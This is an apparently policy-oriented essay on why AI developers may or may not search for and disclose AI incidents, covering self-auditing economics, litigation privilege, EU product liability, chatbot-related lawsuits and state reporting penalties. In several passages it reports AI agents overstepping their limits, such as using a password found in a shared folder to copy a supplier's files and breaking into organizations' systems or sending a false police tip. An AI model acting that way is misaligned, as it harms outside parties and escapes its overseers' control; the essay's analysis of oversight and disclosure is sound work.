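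Companies fear that reporting their own violations will expose them to penalties, as it did the brewer Coors. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how Coors paid for a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then used Coors' disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never otherwise have known about.

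In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm must pay for an investigation to learn what harm it is causing, and can then decide whether to repair it. The regulator may find the harm anyway, and is more likely to if the firm has investigated. In their example, the chance is 30% with an investigation and 15% without one. Suppose the harm is 30 and the fine is 100, so that a firm that investigates but doesn't repair the harm expects to pay 30, exactly the harm it causes. If the repair costs 20, the public would gain 10 from it. But a firm that stays ignorant expects to pay only 15, so investigating and repairing would leave it 5 worse off, even before the cost of the investigation. If the repair costs 40, it isn't worth making, and investigating only doubles the firm's expected fine to 30.

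Pfaff and Sanchirico propose larger fines for firms that haven't investigated. In this example, a fine of 200 would raise those firms' expected cost to 30 as well, so they would no longer save money by not investigating. Because a regulator usually can't see how hard a firm has looked, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest basing the fine on three observable signs.

One option is to base the fine on how the regulator learned of the violation. In the article's example, documents reveal the violation for 70% of the caught firms that investigate themselves, but for only 20% of the caught firms that don't. The regulator could then fine a firm one and a third times the harm when it learns of the violation from a revealing document, and eight times the harm when it doesn't. Allowing for the chance of not being caught, both kinds of firm would expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article's prose gives the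 lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums work only at one and a third.) For an AI developer, thorough logs and incident memos would then offer some protection against the larger fine instead of being a liability.

Another sign is the firm's own disclosure, which earns it a lower fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm might report its minor violations to draw attention away from the serious ones. Their last proposal, "inverse negligence", adds a fine when the regulator finds a harm that the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. This fine punishes a developer for not having found a problem, unlike K, which punishes it for keeping quiet about one it knew of.

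Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, reached a similar result for firms that have to pay for any wrong their employees commit. Monitoring saves the firm money by deterring some wrongs, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest. In their example, if the firm doesn't monitor, five employees break the rules and each has a one in five chance of being caught, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor, only three employees break the rules, but the chance of being caught rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine makes monitoring an even worse deal for the firm. The same arithmetic could apply to AI agents, but they may not fear getting caught, so monitoring would have to reduce incidents by letting staff stop or retrain them.

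Arlen and Kraakman would make the penalty depend on whether the firm monitored properly. Suppose proper monitoring costs 10, the fine is 20, and only firms that didn't monitor have to pay it. A negligent firm that commits five wrongs, each with a one in five chance of a fine, pays 20 on average, while a careful firm pays only the 10 for monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman don't want to let careful firms off entirely, because firms that never pay for harm will do too much of whatever causes it. They prefer a mixed system with high penalties, reduced for firms that monitor, investigate and report, but still large enough to cover the harm. The weakness is that courts have to decide how much monitoring is enough, which would be hard for AI agents because their abilities change every few months. But Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a badly defined duty to monitor will produce some monitoring, while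 strict liability may produce none.

### Does a duty to disclose leave less to disclose?

A company that must publish any bad news it finds may prefer not to look for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows when this effect is strong enough to defeat the purpose of a disclosure rule. In its model, each firm sells a different product and can pay to learn how dangerous it is. Customers can't see the danger, but they draw sensible conclusions from what the firm publishes.

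Under voluntary disclosure, firms publish good test results and withhold bad ones. Customers know this and trust a silent firm less, but they can't assume the worst, because some silent firms never ran the tests. Mandatory disclosure prevents firms from hiding bad results, so customers make better choices with whatever information exists. But fewer firms run the tests, because they would have to publish any bad results. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either system can be better for society when firms aren't liable for harm, or are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where firms pay for all the harm they cause, the two systems lead to the same outcome because customers expect full compensation and ignore the danger.

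That last result probably won't help much with AI incidents, because it depends on victims getting paid, and two of the organizations Claude broke into hadn't noticed. The case for voluntary disclosure is also weaker for AI incidents, because it depends on firms finding and publishing good news. An incident report is bad news by definition, though a search can also produce good news, as when Anthropic's wider search found no further incidents of similar severity. However, an AI developer, unlike the firms in the model, can use what it learns to make its product safer, and b gives it a reason to look even when it has to disclose what it finds.

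A developer that has never reported an incident may be safe, secretive or not looking, and outsiders can't easily tell which, so a secretive developer can pass for one that knows of no incidents. Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that strong whistleblower protection makes silence more informative, since people could expect to hear eventually about flagrant violations. This helps outsiders tell safe developers from secretive ones, but it is less useful for identifying developers that never look, because their employees may have nothing to reveal.

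Three recent works on AI study related questions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which incidents reduce customers' satisfaction with an AI provider, and reduce it more for providers with a larger market share. The simulation leaves out whistleblowers and regulators who uncover hidden failures during audits, two of the main ways to raise p. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study minimum safety standards, so it covers how much companies invest in safety but not what they disclose. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a legal article, comes closest to addressing companies' motives. It treats secrecy about algorithms as a strategic choice by the companies that build and use them, and argues that trade secrecy claims can shield behavior that harms the public.

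### What a report is worth to everyone else

The developer's calculation leaves out the benefit to others. For example, OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic's search, but OpenAI bore the downsides of announcing and got none of the benefit of what Anthropic found.

Let V be what everyone else gains when a developer finds an incident and reports it. From the public's point of view, fines and damages mostly move money from one party to another, so they drop out, and a search is worth making if

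c < q·d·(b + V).

With V = 50 and the other figures as before, the public would want the developer to spend up to 2.75 million on the search. The developer would spend at most 0.24 million in the table's first row and nothing in the second. Even if reporting were free, it would spend no more than 1.25 million. A reward for reporting could in principle make up the difference, but Arlen and Kraakman reject payments to firms, partly because a firm might encourage misconduct to collect the reward for reporting it. The alternative is to require the developer to carry out the search.

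V can be large because reports are worth more together than separately. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents. It cites the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice data and used it to develop better practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. Reports can also benefit government, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested. Regulators can use reports of harm after a model's release to see where they could use existing powers and where they lack the powers they need.

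Developers also benefit from each other's reports, but that doesn't mean they will report. Suppose three developers each know of one incident, and concealment carries no extra penalty. Each loses 30 by reporting and 20 by staying silent, so reporting leaves it 10 worse off. If each report is worth 8 to each of the other two developers, all three would be better off if they all reported, since each would gain 16 from the others' reports and lose 10 from its own. But each is still better off by 10 if it stays silent, whatever the others do.

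The gap is probably widest for near misses. Because nobody has been harmed, H may be only 20, and silence then costs the developer just 16 even with K = 60. A penalty that would have made the developer report an actual incident therefore doesn't make it report a near miss. Yet other developers can learn almost as much from a near miss as from an incident, without anyone being harmed.

### What the model leaves out

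The model treats each incident as a separate decision, but developers deal with the same regulators, customers and rivals for years. Suppose a company has five unreported incidents, each with a 20% chance of being discovered. The chance that at least one is discovered is 67%. If that one leads investigators to the other four, silence costs about 340 in total with K = 1, while reporting all five costs 150. A long record of concealment can therefore make reporting cheaper than silence. But it can also discourage reporting, because a company that has hidden one incident may fear that reporting the next will lead investigators to the first.

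A developer might also benefit from reporting by gaining a good reputation. Arlen and Kraakman expect reputation to work best as an incentive when others quickly notice a lapse and losing their trust harms the firm. They point out that employees who see their firm report some cases of wrongdoing can't tell whether it reports them all. Outsiders who see an AI developer report some incidents have the same difficulty.

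The model also treats the developer as a single decision-maker. In a real company, the engineer who finds an incident may have built the faulty test, and the manager who would pay for a search may have left before anyone sues. Arlen and Kraakman assume that firms maximize profit, but they acknowledge that managers of publicly traded companies bear much of the cost of policing without directly bearing the firm's liability. Angelucci and Han study reduced penalties for employees who report their own misconduct, and write that such schemes are rare. Schemes for companies are more common and often protect the employees involved as well. Staff may also care more about safety than the company's finances would justify, and so may search without permission or tell outsiders what they know. The company's p then depends on how it treats employees who report problems to it.

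Knowledge can also get lost inside a company, as happened at OpenAI with the agents' message board. The model does not account for companies in which one team knows about an incident and another decides how to respond.

Finally, the model assumes that the developer can pay. A small company with 120 in total assets can't lose 160, so a K of 60 works like a K of 20. Its expected loss from silence is at most 24, so it keeps quiet where a richer company would report. Kaplow and Shavell limit fines to the offender's wealth for this reason. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that penalties tied to a duty may work better when a firm could go bankrupt.

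A large enough disaster can bankrupt even the largest developer. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. They think that covering the most extreme risks may require a dedicated mutual insurer for frontier developers, or government backing. Harm beyond the point of bankruptcy adds nothing to H, so the developer's financial reason to look for early signs of such a disaster would come mostly from b, since an early repair might save the company.

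## What does a developer risk in court, with regulators and in the market when it reports?

In the last section's model, the cost of self-reporting was a single number, R. Much of that cost depends on what other people do with the report. Victims can use it in a lawsuit, officials can open investigations, and investors and customers can leave.

### What a candid memo proves

Suppose an engineer reads the logs of the AI agent from the opening section, which found a password in a shared folder and used it to copy files from a supplier's database. In a frank memo to her manager, she writes that the agent copied the files on March 3 and that somebody closed the alert a monitoring tool raised that day. She adds that the same thing had happened twice before and that nothing stops agents from using passwords they find. The developer tells the supplier in May, and the supplier sues for negligence.

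The memo helps the supplier prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the supplier's loss. After two earlier cases, the developer could have foreseen a third, and the missing control was a cheap precaution that it didn't take. The dates show that the supplier lost two months in which it could have changed the password. US courts generally treat what employees write about their own work as the company's statement, so the hearsay rule won't keep the memo out of evidence.

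The memo could also raise the damages. California allows punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for conduct such as consciously disregarding other people's safety. To win them from a company, a plaintiff has to tie the conduct to an officer, a director or a manager with real authority. That gives staff a reason not to tell senior people about problems.

Even if nobody had read the logs, the developer could lose, because negligence covers dangers that a careful company would have noticed. But the supplier would need expert witnesses to show what such a company would have noticed, and the developer would call its own.

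Some memos help the defense. If the engineer had written that her team blocked the password within an hour and phoned the supplier the same day, the developer's lawyers would want the jury to see her memo. Candid accounts of slow or careless responses do the most damage, and other developers could probably learn the most from them.

### Can the supplier get the memo?

In US federal court, a plaintiff normally gets litigation discovery only after filing a complaint with enough facts to make its claim plausible. A supplier that knows only that somebody copied its files can't file such a complaint, because it doesn't know whom to sue. A public report from the developer supplies the missing facts. In discovery, the supplier can then demand any document that is relevant, proportionate to the case and not privileged.

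Once a developer has reason to expect a lawsuit, it must preserve the evidence, including any memo an engineer wrote about the incident. If it deletes the memo to keep it from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to assume that the memo was damaging. But no general rule of evidence requires engineers to write such memos.

In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They ask developers for records including tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Hoefer points out that a candid report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

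Two protections that Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* might keep the supplier from obtaining some of these documents. Attorney-client privilege extends to confidential communications with outside experts whom the lawyers rely on when giving advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. The second is weaker, since a plaintiff can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent.

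The engineer's memo to her manager has neither protection. If she had given the same account to the company's lawyers in answer to their questions, it would probably be privileged, though the supplier could still question her under oath about what she saw.

### Why Capital One had to hand over its report

The hardest cases involve reports by outside investigators. In 2019 a breach at the American bank Capital One exposed the personal data of about 100 million customers. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the two signed an agreement with the security firm Mandiant, which would investigate at the lawyers' direction and send them its findings. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In June 2020 a federal judge in the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to produce it (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*).

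The court applied a two-part test. First, litigation had to be a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, which it plainly was. Second, the bank had to prove that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit, and it failed. The bank had signed a services agreement with Mandiant in 2015 so that it could respond quickly to an incident. Its January 2019 work order covered the same services as the later agreement with the lawyers, and already called for a final report. The bank first paid from money classed as "business critical" spending, and relabeled later payments as legal expenses. The report went to its board, its financial regulators, its auditor and dozens of employees.

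Other companies have succeeded in protecting their investigations. After a breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation to find out what had happened and a separate one for its lawyers, and in 2015 a judge upheld its claim to protect the second. Capital One pointed to a short internal report as its own parallel investigation, but the court saw no evidence that Mandiant would have written anything like it. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* describes the Capital One ruling as in tension with more flexible decisions, which can protect a report that also has business uses if preparing for litigation was a key reason for it. A developer that commissions a report may not know which standard a court will later apply.

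AI developers would often struggle to meet the second part of the Capital One test. The EU's Code of Practice requires a root cause analysis after every serious incident, and the American guidance recommends one. US courts generally don't treat documents that a company writes to satisfy a regulator as preparation for litigation, so work-product protection is likely to cover less of a developer's analysis when a reporting rule requires more detail. Voluntarily sending a privileged analysis to the authority is also risky, because most federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that this waives the privilege against private plaintiffs too, unless a statute preserves it.

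The table shows how these rules would probably apply to the supplier's lawsuit.

| Document | Can the supplier usually get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the agent's actions | Yes | They are ordinary business records |
| Engineer's memo to her manager | Yes | She wrote it for business reasons |
| Engineer's answers to the company's lawyers | No | Attorney-client privilege, though not for the facts |
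| Outside investigators' report | Depends on the court | The test is how far litigation was the reason for it |
| Self-report to an authority | Usually | It serves a regulatory purpose, though a statute may protect it |

### Does fixing the fault count against the developer?

After the incident, the developer changes its software so that agents can't use passwords they find. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 mostly prevents the supplier from telling the jury that the developer could have done this all along. Plaintiffs can't use a later repair to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, because lawmakers didn't want companies to put off repairs for fear of how the repairs would look. Plaintiffs can still use a repair for other purposes, for example if the developer claims that it was impossible.

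The rule has two gaps that matter for AI incidents. The first is that it covers only repairs a company makes after the injury. Suppose the developer had made a partial repair in February, after the second near miss, and the agent got around it in March. The repair came before the supplier's loss, so the rule wouldn't keep it out of evidence. The rule therefore gives the least protection to repairs made after near misses, although those are the ones that can prevent harm altogether.

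The rule also protects the repair but not necessarily the investigation that led to it. Two federal appeals courts held, in 1986 and 1992, that tests and reports after an accident aren't themselves remedial measures. So even if a jury never hears that the developer blocked the use of passwords, it could still read the memo explaining why the block was needed.

State courts can be less protective. California's supreme court held in 1974 that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability claims, where a plaintiff must prove a defect but not carelessness.

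### What lawyers tell investigators not to write

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied what companies do about these risks. They conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). Baker (2022), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, says they also interviewed companies' own security teams and insurance brokers. A related paper, *Lessons Lost*, combined 69 expert interviews with data on commercial relationships and an online workshop to check the results, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *How Attorneys Are Harming Cybersecurity Incident Response*.

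Schwarcz and colleagues found in interviews that a company that suspects a breach often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer then runs the whole response. These lawyers frequently tell forensic firms not to recommend improvements, and restrict direct contact between the investigators and the company. They also insist on investigators who don't know the client's network well, since an existing relationship with the investigators, like Capital One's, can defeat a claim of protection. They routinely refuse to share written findings with insurers, regulators and the police.

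After the Capital One ruling, many lawyers became stricter with forensic firms. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often tell these firms not to write a final report, especially when the findings suggest that the client's security was poor. As a result, the worst failures are the least likely to be explained in writing, and the company's technical staff who have to repair them may never get a full account of what went wrong.

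Interviews are good evidence that these practices exist and of the reasons people give for them. They don't measure how much the practices harm security, and investigators who resent working under lawyers may have been glad to complain. Still, the explanation fits the legal rules well, because a plaintiff can use a written recommendation to identify a precaution the company had failed to take.

The study found much less effect on security work before a breach. The law is relatively clear that companies can't protect most documents about this work from disclosure, yet Schwarcz and colleagues found limited evidence that the risk changed what companies did. This is a useful check on the last section's model, because it suggests that companies don't stop looking for weaknesses just because a plaintiff might read the results.

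How far this applies to AI depends on what the developer is doing. Routine monitoring and testing resemble security work before a breach, so the fear of litigation may not suppress them much. Searching old logs for past break-ins is closer to a breach investigation, because it may turn up a victim with a claim. Lawyers will want to control such a search. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI's legal advisers had resisted a wider investigation after the wiki episode, but OpenAI denied this.

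Unlike a bank with a breach, which usually needs an outside firm to investigate, an AI developer has the logs and many of the best experts in house. Its engineers discuss an incident in chat messages and shared documents long before a lawyer arrives, and plaintiffs can usually obtain those. Its lawyers also have more reason for caution, because the developer may be legally responsible for what its own model did, while the bank is itself a victim of the attack. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of their incidents and let outsiders read transcripts. No one in the Schwarcz study describes lawyers allowing that much openness, and it may not last once victims start to sue.

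### The EU's new rules on evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

The developer's knowledge matters less under these rules than in a negligence suit. The rules allow a defense for defects that nobody could have found with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, except in member states that have opted out of it. This defense depends on the knowledge available to anyone, so a developer can't use it merely because it never looked for the defect.

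Under Article 9, the court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds if claimants present enough evidence to make their claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. This is a substantial change for the many EU countries that have nothing as broad as American litigation discovery.

Under Article 10, the court presumes that a product is defective in any of these situations:

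- The developer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

Another presumption covers technically complex cases, which will probably include many about AI. If the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link even after disclosure, they only have to show that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

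A developer could therefore lose the case by withholding a damaging incident report from the court. It is less clear what happens to a developer that never wrote one. It can't disclose logs it didn't keep, and the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at its disposal". But if the lack of records makes the defect so hard to prove, the claimant may benefit from the presumption for complex cases. Keeping no records looks like a weaker defense here than in an American negligence suit.

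The directive also makes it risky for a developer to find a fault and leave it unfixed, because the developer can be liable for a defect caused by the lack of a safety update it could have supplied. A court considers recalls and similar steps when deciding whether a product is defective, but the directive's preamble states that they don't by themselves create a presumption of defect.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, so none of the organizations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into could have used it. It matters more for people harmed by a chatbot.

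### Suits that treat detection as knowledge

Plaintiffs can use a developer's own detection against it, as in the lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her conversations with ChatGPT, and the company had closed her account. According to the Associated Press (2026), OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the police at the time but didn't, and that it came forward after the shooting. She had meanwhile opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about.

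The earliest claim, filed in British Columbia in March for a 12-year-old girl who survived, relied on the flag. CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* quotes the claim's allegation that OpenAI "had specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning of a mass casualty event". Seven families sued in April, accusing the company of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

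Thirty more complaints, filed in federal court in San Francisco on September 2, focus on what happened inside OpenAI (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*). They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, and that the company's public relations side overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the executive named in the complaints had been involved, and denied that public relations played any part in such decisions. British Columbia's suit similarly alleges that leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

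No court has decided whether these allegations are true or whether OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police. In its motions to dismiss, OpenAI argues that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A company would find it much harder to argue that it couldn't have known if its own staff had flagged and banned the user, although it could still dispute how serious the threat looked.

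Plaintiffs had used this approach before Tumbler Ridge. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the parents' law firm, Edelson PC, repeats the allegation that OpenAI's monitoring had repeatedly flagged Adam's messages.

These cases differ from the break-ins of 2026, because the main danger came from a user and the question is whether OpenAI should have warned the police about her. But they fit the second row of the earlier model's table. The plaintiffs blame OpenAI for detecting a danger and keeping quiet, which gives a developer a reason to report what it finds, but also a reason to flag less. (Fewer flags could also mean more shootings, and plaintiffs can argue that a careful company would have looked.)

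On December 3 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the chat logs unsealed on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives her reasons: OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for secrecy, much of the material had already appeared in the press, and the province whose privacy law OpenAI invoked opposed the sealing. In the Capital One case, by contrast, the bank gave its report to the plaintiffs under a protective order, which limited who could see it. A developer can't count on such privacy lasting, because the public normally has a strong right to see documents filed with important motions.

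### Investigators and new liability laws

Bond counted more than 30 suits, most of them about ChatGPT, against OpenAI and other AI companies over harm involving chatbot users before the September complaints. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while failing to warn users of its dangers. Florida's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation over the university shooting. Prosecutors can obtain documents before they decide whether to bring a case, so a candid internal report may reach them earlier than it would reach a private plaintiff.

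Members of Congress have questioned OpenAI too. Individual members can't force a company to answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena.

Several proposals in Congress would increase developers' legal risk. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care, which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft, whose text had not been published, would also override state AI laws. In the autumn, a bipartisan group of senators called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat proposed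 a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

The senators argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents, and it probably would. But it could also give them less reason to report incidents. Suppose a new law adds 50 (million dollars, as before) to what victims can recover. Victims will certainly sue if the developer reports, but there is only a one in five chance that they find out if it keeps quiet. In the earlier example with K = 60, the developer reported because reporting cost 30 and silence cost 32. Now reporting costs 80 and silence costs 42, so it keeps quiet. The value to the developer of finding the incident also falls slightly, from b − 10 to b − 12.

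The result depends on the victim not finding out without the report. If victims would have found out anyway, as Hugging Face did, the developer faces the extra 50 whether or not it reports, so the extra 50 doesn't discourage reporting. Higher liability is therefore most likely to suppress reports of incidents that only the developer can see.

### What investors and customers do

Companies also worry that bad news will hurt their share price. The best evidence comes from data breaches and suggests that an ordinary disclosure often does little damage. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) found that share values fell by about 0.7% in the month after companies disclosed an attack themselves, and by about 3.6% in the month after outsiders revealed an attack that companies had withheld.

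Amir and colleagues concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, which would have cost more however the news came out. Concealment therefore doesn't explain all of the fivefold difference in losses. They also estimated that companies disclose when investors already think there is about a 40% chance of an attack, so many of the voluntary disclosures may have come from companies that expected the news to get out.

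Shareholder losses also depend on the type of harm. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found significant losses for shareholders when attackers took customers' financial information, along with slower sales growth at large companies and retailers. Other attacks had little effect. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, investors might care much less about an agent that breaks into a stranger's server than about one that leaks the records of its developer's customers. Nobody has data on enough AI incidents to test this yet.

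A stock-market listing adds legal risk. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which describes the company and is filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, contains a material falsehood or misleading omission, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company preparing to list therefore has a strong reason to search for bad news and publish it first. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip in the same month that it filed its registration statement, although it would have had reasons to disclose them anyway.

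After the offering, the incentive to report is more mixed. Investors who sue for securities fraud generally have to show a misleading statement and an intent to deceive, or something close to it. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence isn't enough under the main antifraud rule, though a half-truth can be, which can give a company reason to say less. Anthropic corrected its first explanation of its break-ins after six weeks. The mistake was honest as far as anyone knows, but a listed company that makes such a correction may be sued if its shares fall in response.

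Staying silent about a flaw can be expensive, as it was for Google's parent company, Alphabet. In March 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had let outside apps see private profile data from up to 500,000 accounts. It kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it couldn't tell whose data anyone had taken. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators and comparisons with Facebook, which was then in a privacy scandal. Google told nobody, and Alphabet stated in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw and the memo in October. Shareholders sued, and the memo became evidence of what executives knew. An appeals court allowed much of the case to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million.

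### Do open companies draw more scrutiny than silent ones?

The memo's warning was reasonable, since companies that report incidents do attract attention. After Anthropic reported that its model had sent a false tip, the Philadelphia police criticized the company for taking about two months to detect and report it. According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. The White House responded to Anthropic's October disclosures by telling all AI developers to report incidents immediately. A developer that had the same problem and said nothing would have avoided the police criticism and faced the new demand anyway.

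That is a disadvantage, but the police were complaining about the delay. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic had noticed the tip, so earlier detection would have spared the company much of the criticism. OpenAI did not clearly fare better with its handling of the wiki episode, because it eventually had to explain both the agents' behavior and its own silence.

Published reports also increase the legal risk for companies that stay silent, because negligence depends partly on what a company could have foreseen. In early 2026 a developer might have argued that nobody expected a model to mistake a real company's systems for part of a test. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports have made that argument much weaker, so a developer that hasn't checked its own tests will find it harder to defend itself.

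Reporting incidents openly may help a developer win business from companies that are nervous about AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted to deliberately slowing their adoption of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions, and another in which more than 90% of respondents wanted insurance designed for the risks of frontier AI. They recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A developer that refused to write one could then lose an insurance payout, which would counter the advice lawyers give against writing such reports after data breaches.

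How much customers reward openness, or punish bad news, also depends on whether they can switch to another developer. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. A business that drops one of them after an incident will probably move to one of the other two, and it may know less about the new supplier's incidents than about the old one's.

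## Are penalties for not reporting large enough to matter?

A developer that doesn't report an incident may avoid lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Reporting laws are meant to counter that incentive by fining developers that fail to report. In California, New York and Illinois, the maximum fines are too low to matter much to a frontier developer. The European Union's maximum is far higher, but the EU has not yet tested it.

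### What a missing report can cost

The table gives the maximum penalty for failing to report an incident, and what share that is of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which was about $13 billion. OpenAI almost certainly earned more in 2026, so the state fines are an even smaller share of that year's revenue. The state rows are based on the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the act published by the Illinois General Assembly.

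| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of revenue | Who enforces it | Who is liable | What the enforcer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.008% | Attorney General, in court | Large frontier developers | A critical safety incident, and no report within 15 days of "discovering" it |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 0.008%, then 0.023% | Attorney General, in court | Large frontier developers | A critical safety incident, and no report within 72 hours of a determination or a reasonable belief |
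| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 0.008%, then 0.023% | Attorney General, in court | Large frontier developers | A critical safety incident, and no report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% | European Commission | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | An intentional or negligent breach of the duty to report |

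The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, an amount OpenAI took in about every 40 minutes in 2025. Even for the smallest company the law can fine, with revenue just above $500 million, one such fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for OpenAI would be about $390 million.

The state laws don't require proof that the company meant to hide anything. But an attorney general must show when the developer discovered the incident, or when it had enough facts to believe one had occurred, and most of that evidence is inside the company. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private lawsuits, so victims can't bring the case themselves, while California's law has no express bar. In each state, enforcement depends on the attorney general deciding to sue.

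The state laws also set no daily penalty for late incident reports, so a developer that reports a year late faces the same maximum penalty as one that reports a week late. Illinois does charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it is late in filing a separate disclosure statement, which identifies the company and its owners.

Lawmakers in California and New York had considered much larger fines. California cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the state legislature, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the law's weakening to tech industry lobbying. New York reduced its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The New York Law Journal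 (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest" and reported that the governor had pressed for lower penalties.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped the fine for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum would have been $50 million. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

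### The fine and the chance of paying it

In the earlier model of a developer's choice, K was the extra penalty for concealing a known incident. K combines the size of the fine with the chance that an authority imposes it once the incident has come out. A company that cares only about average cost would treat a one-in-ten chance of a $100 million fine about the same as a $10 million fine that is certain.

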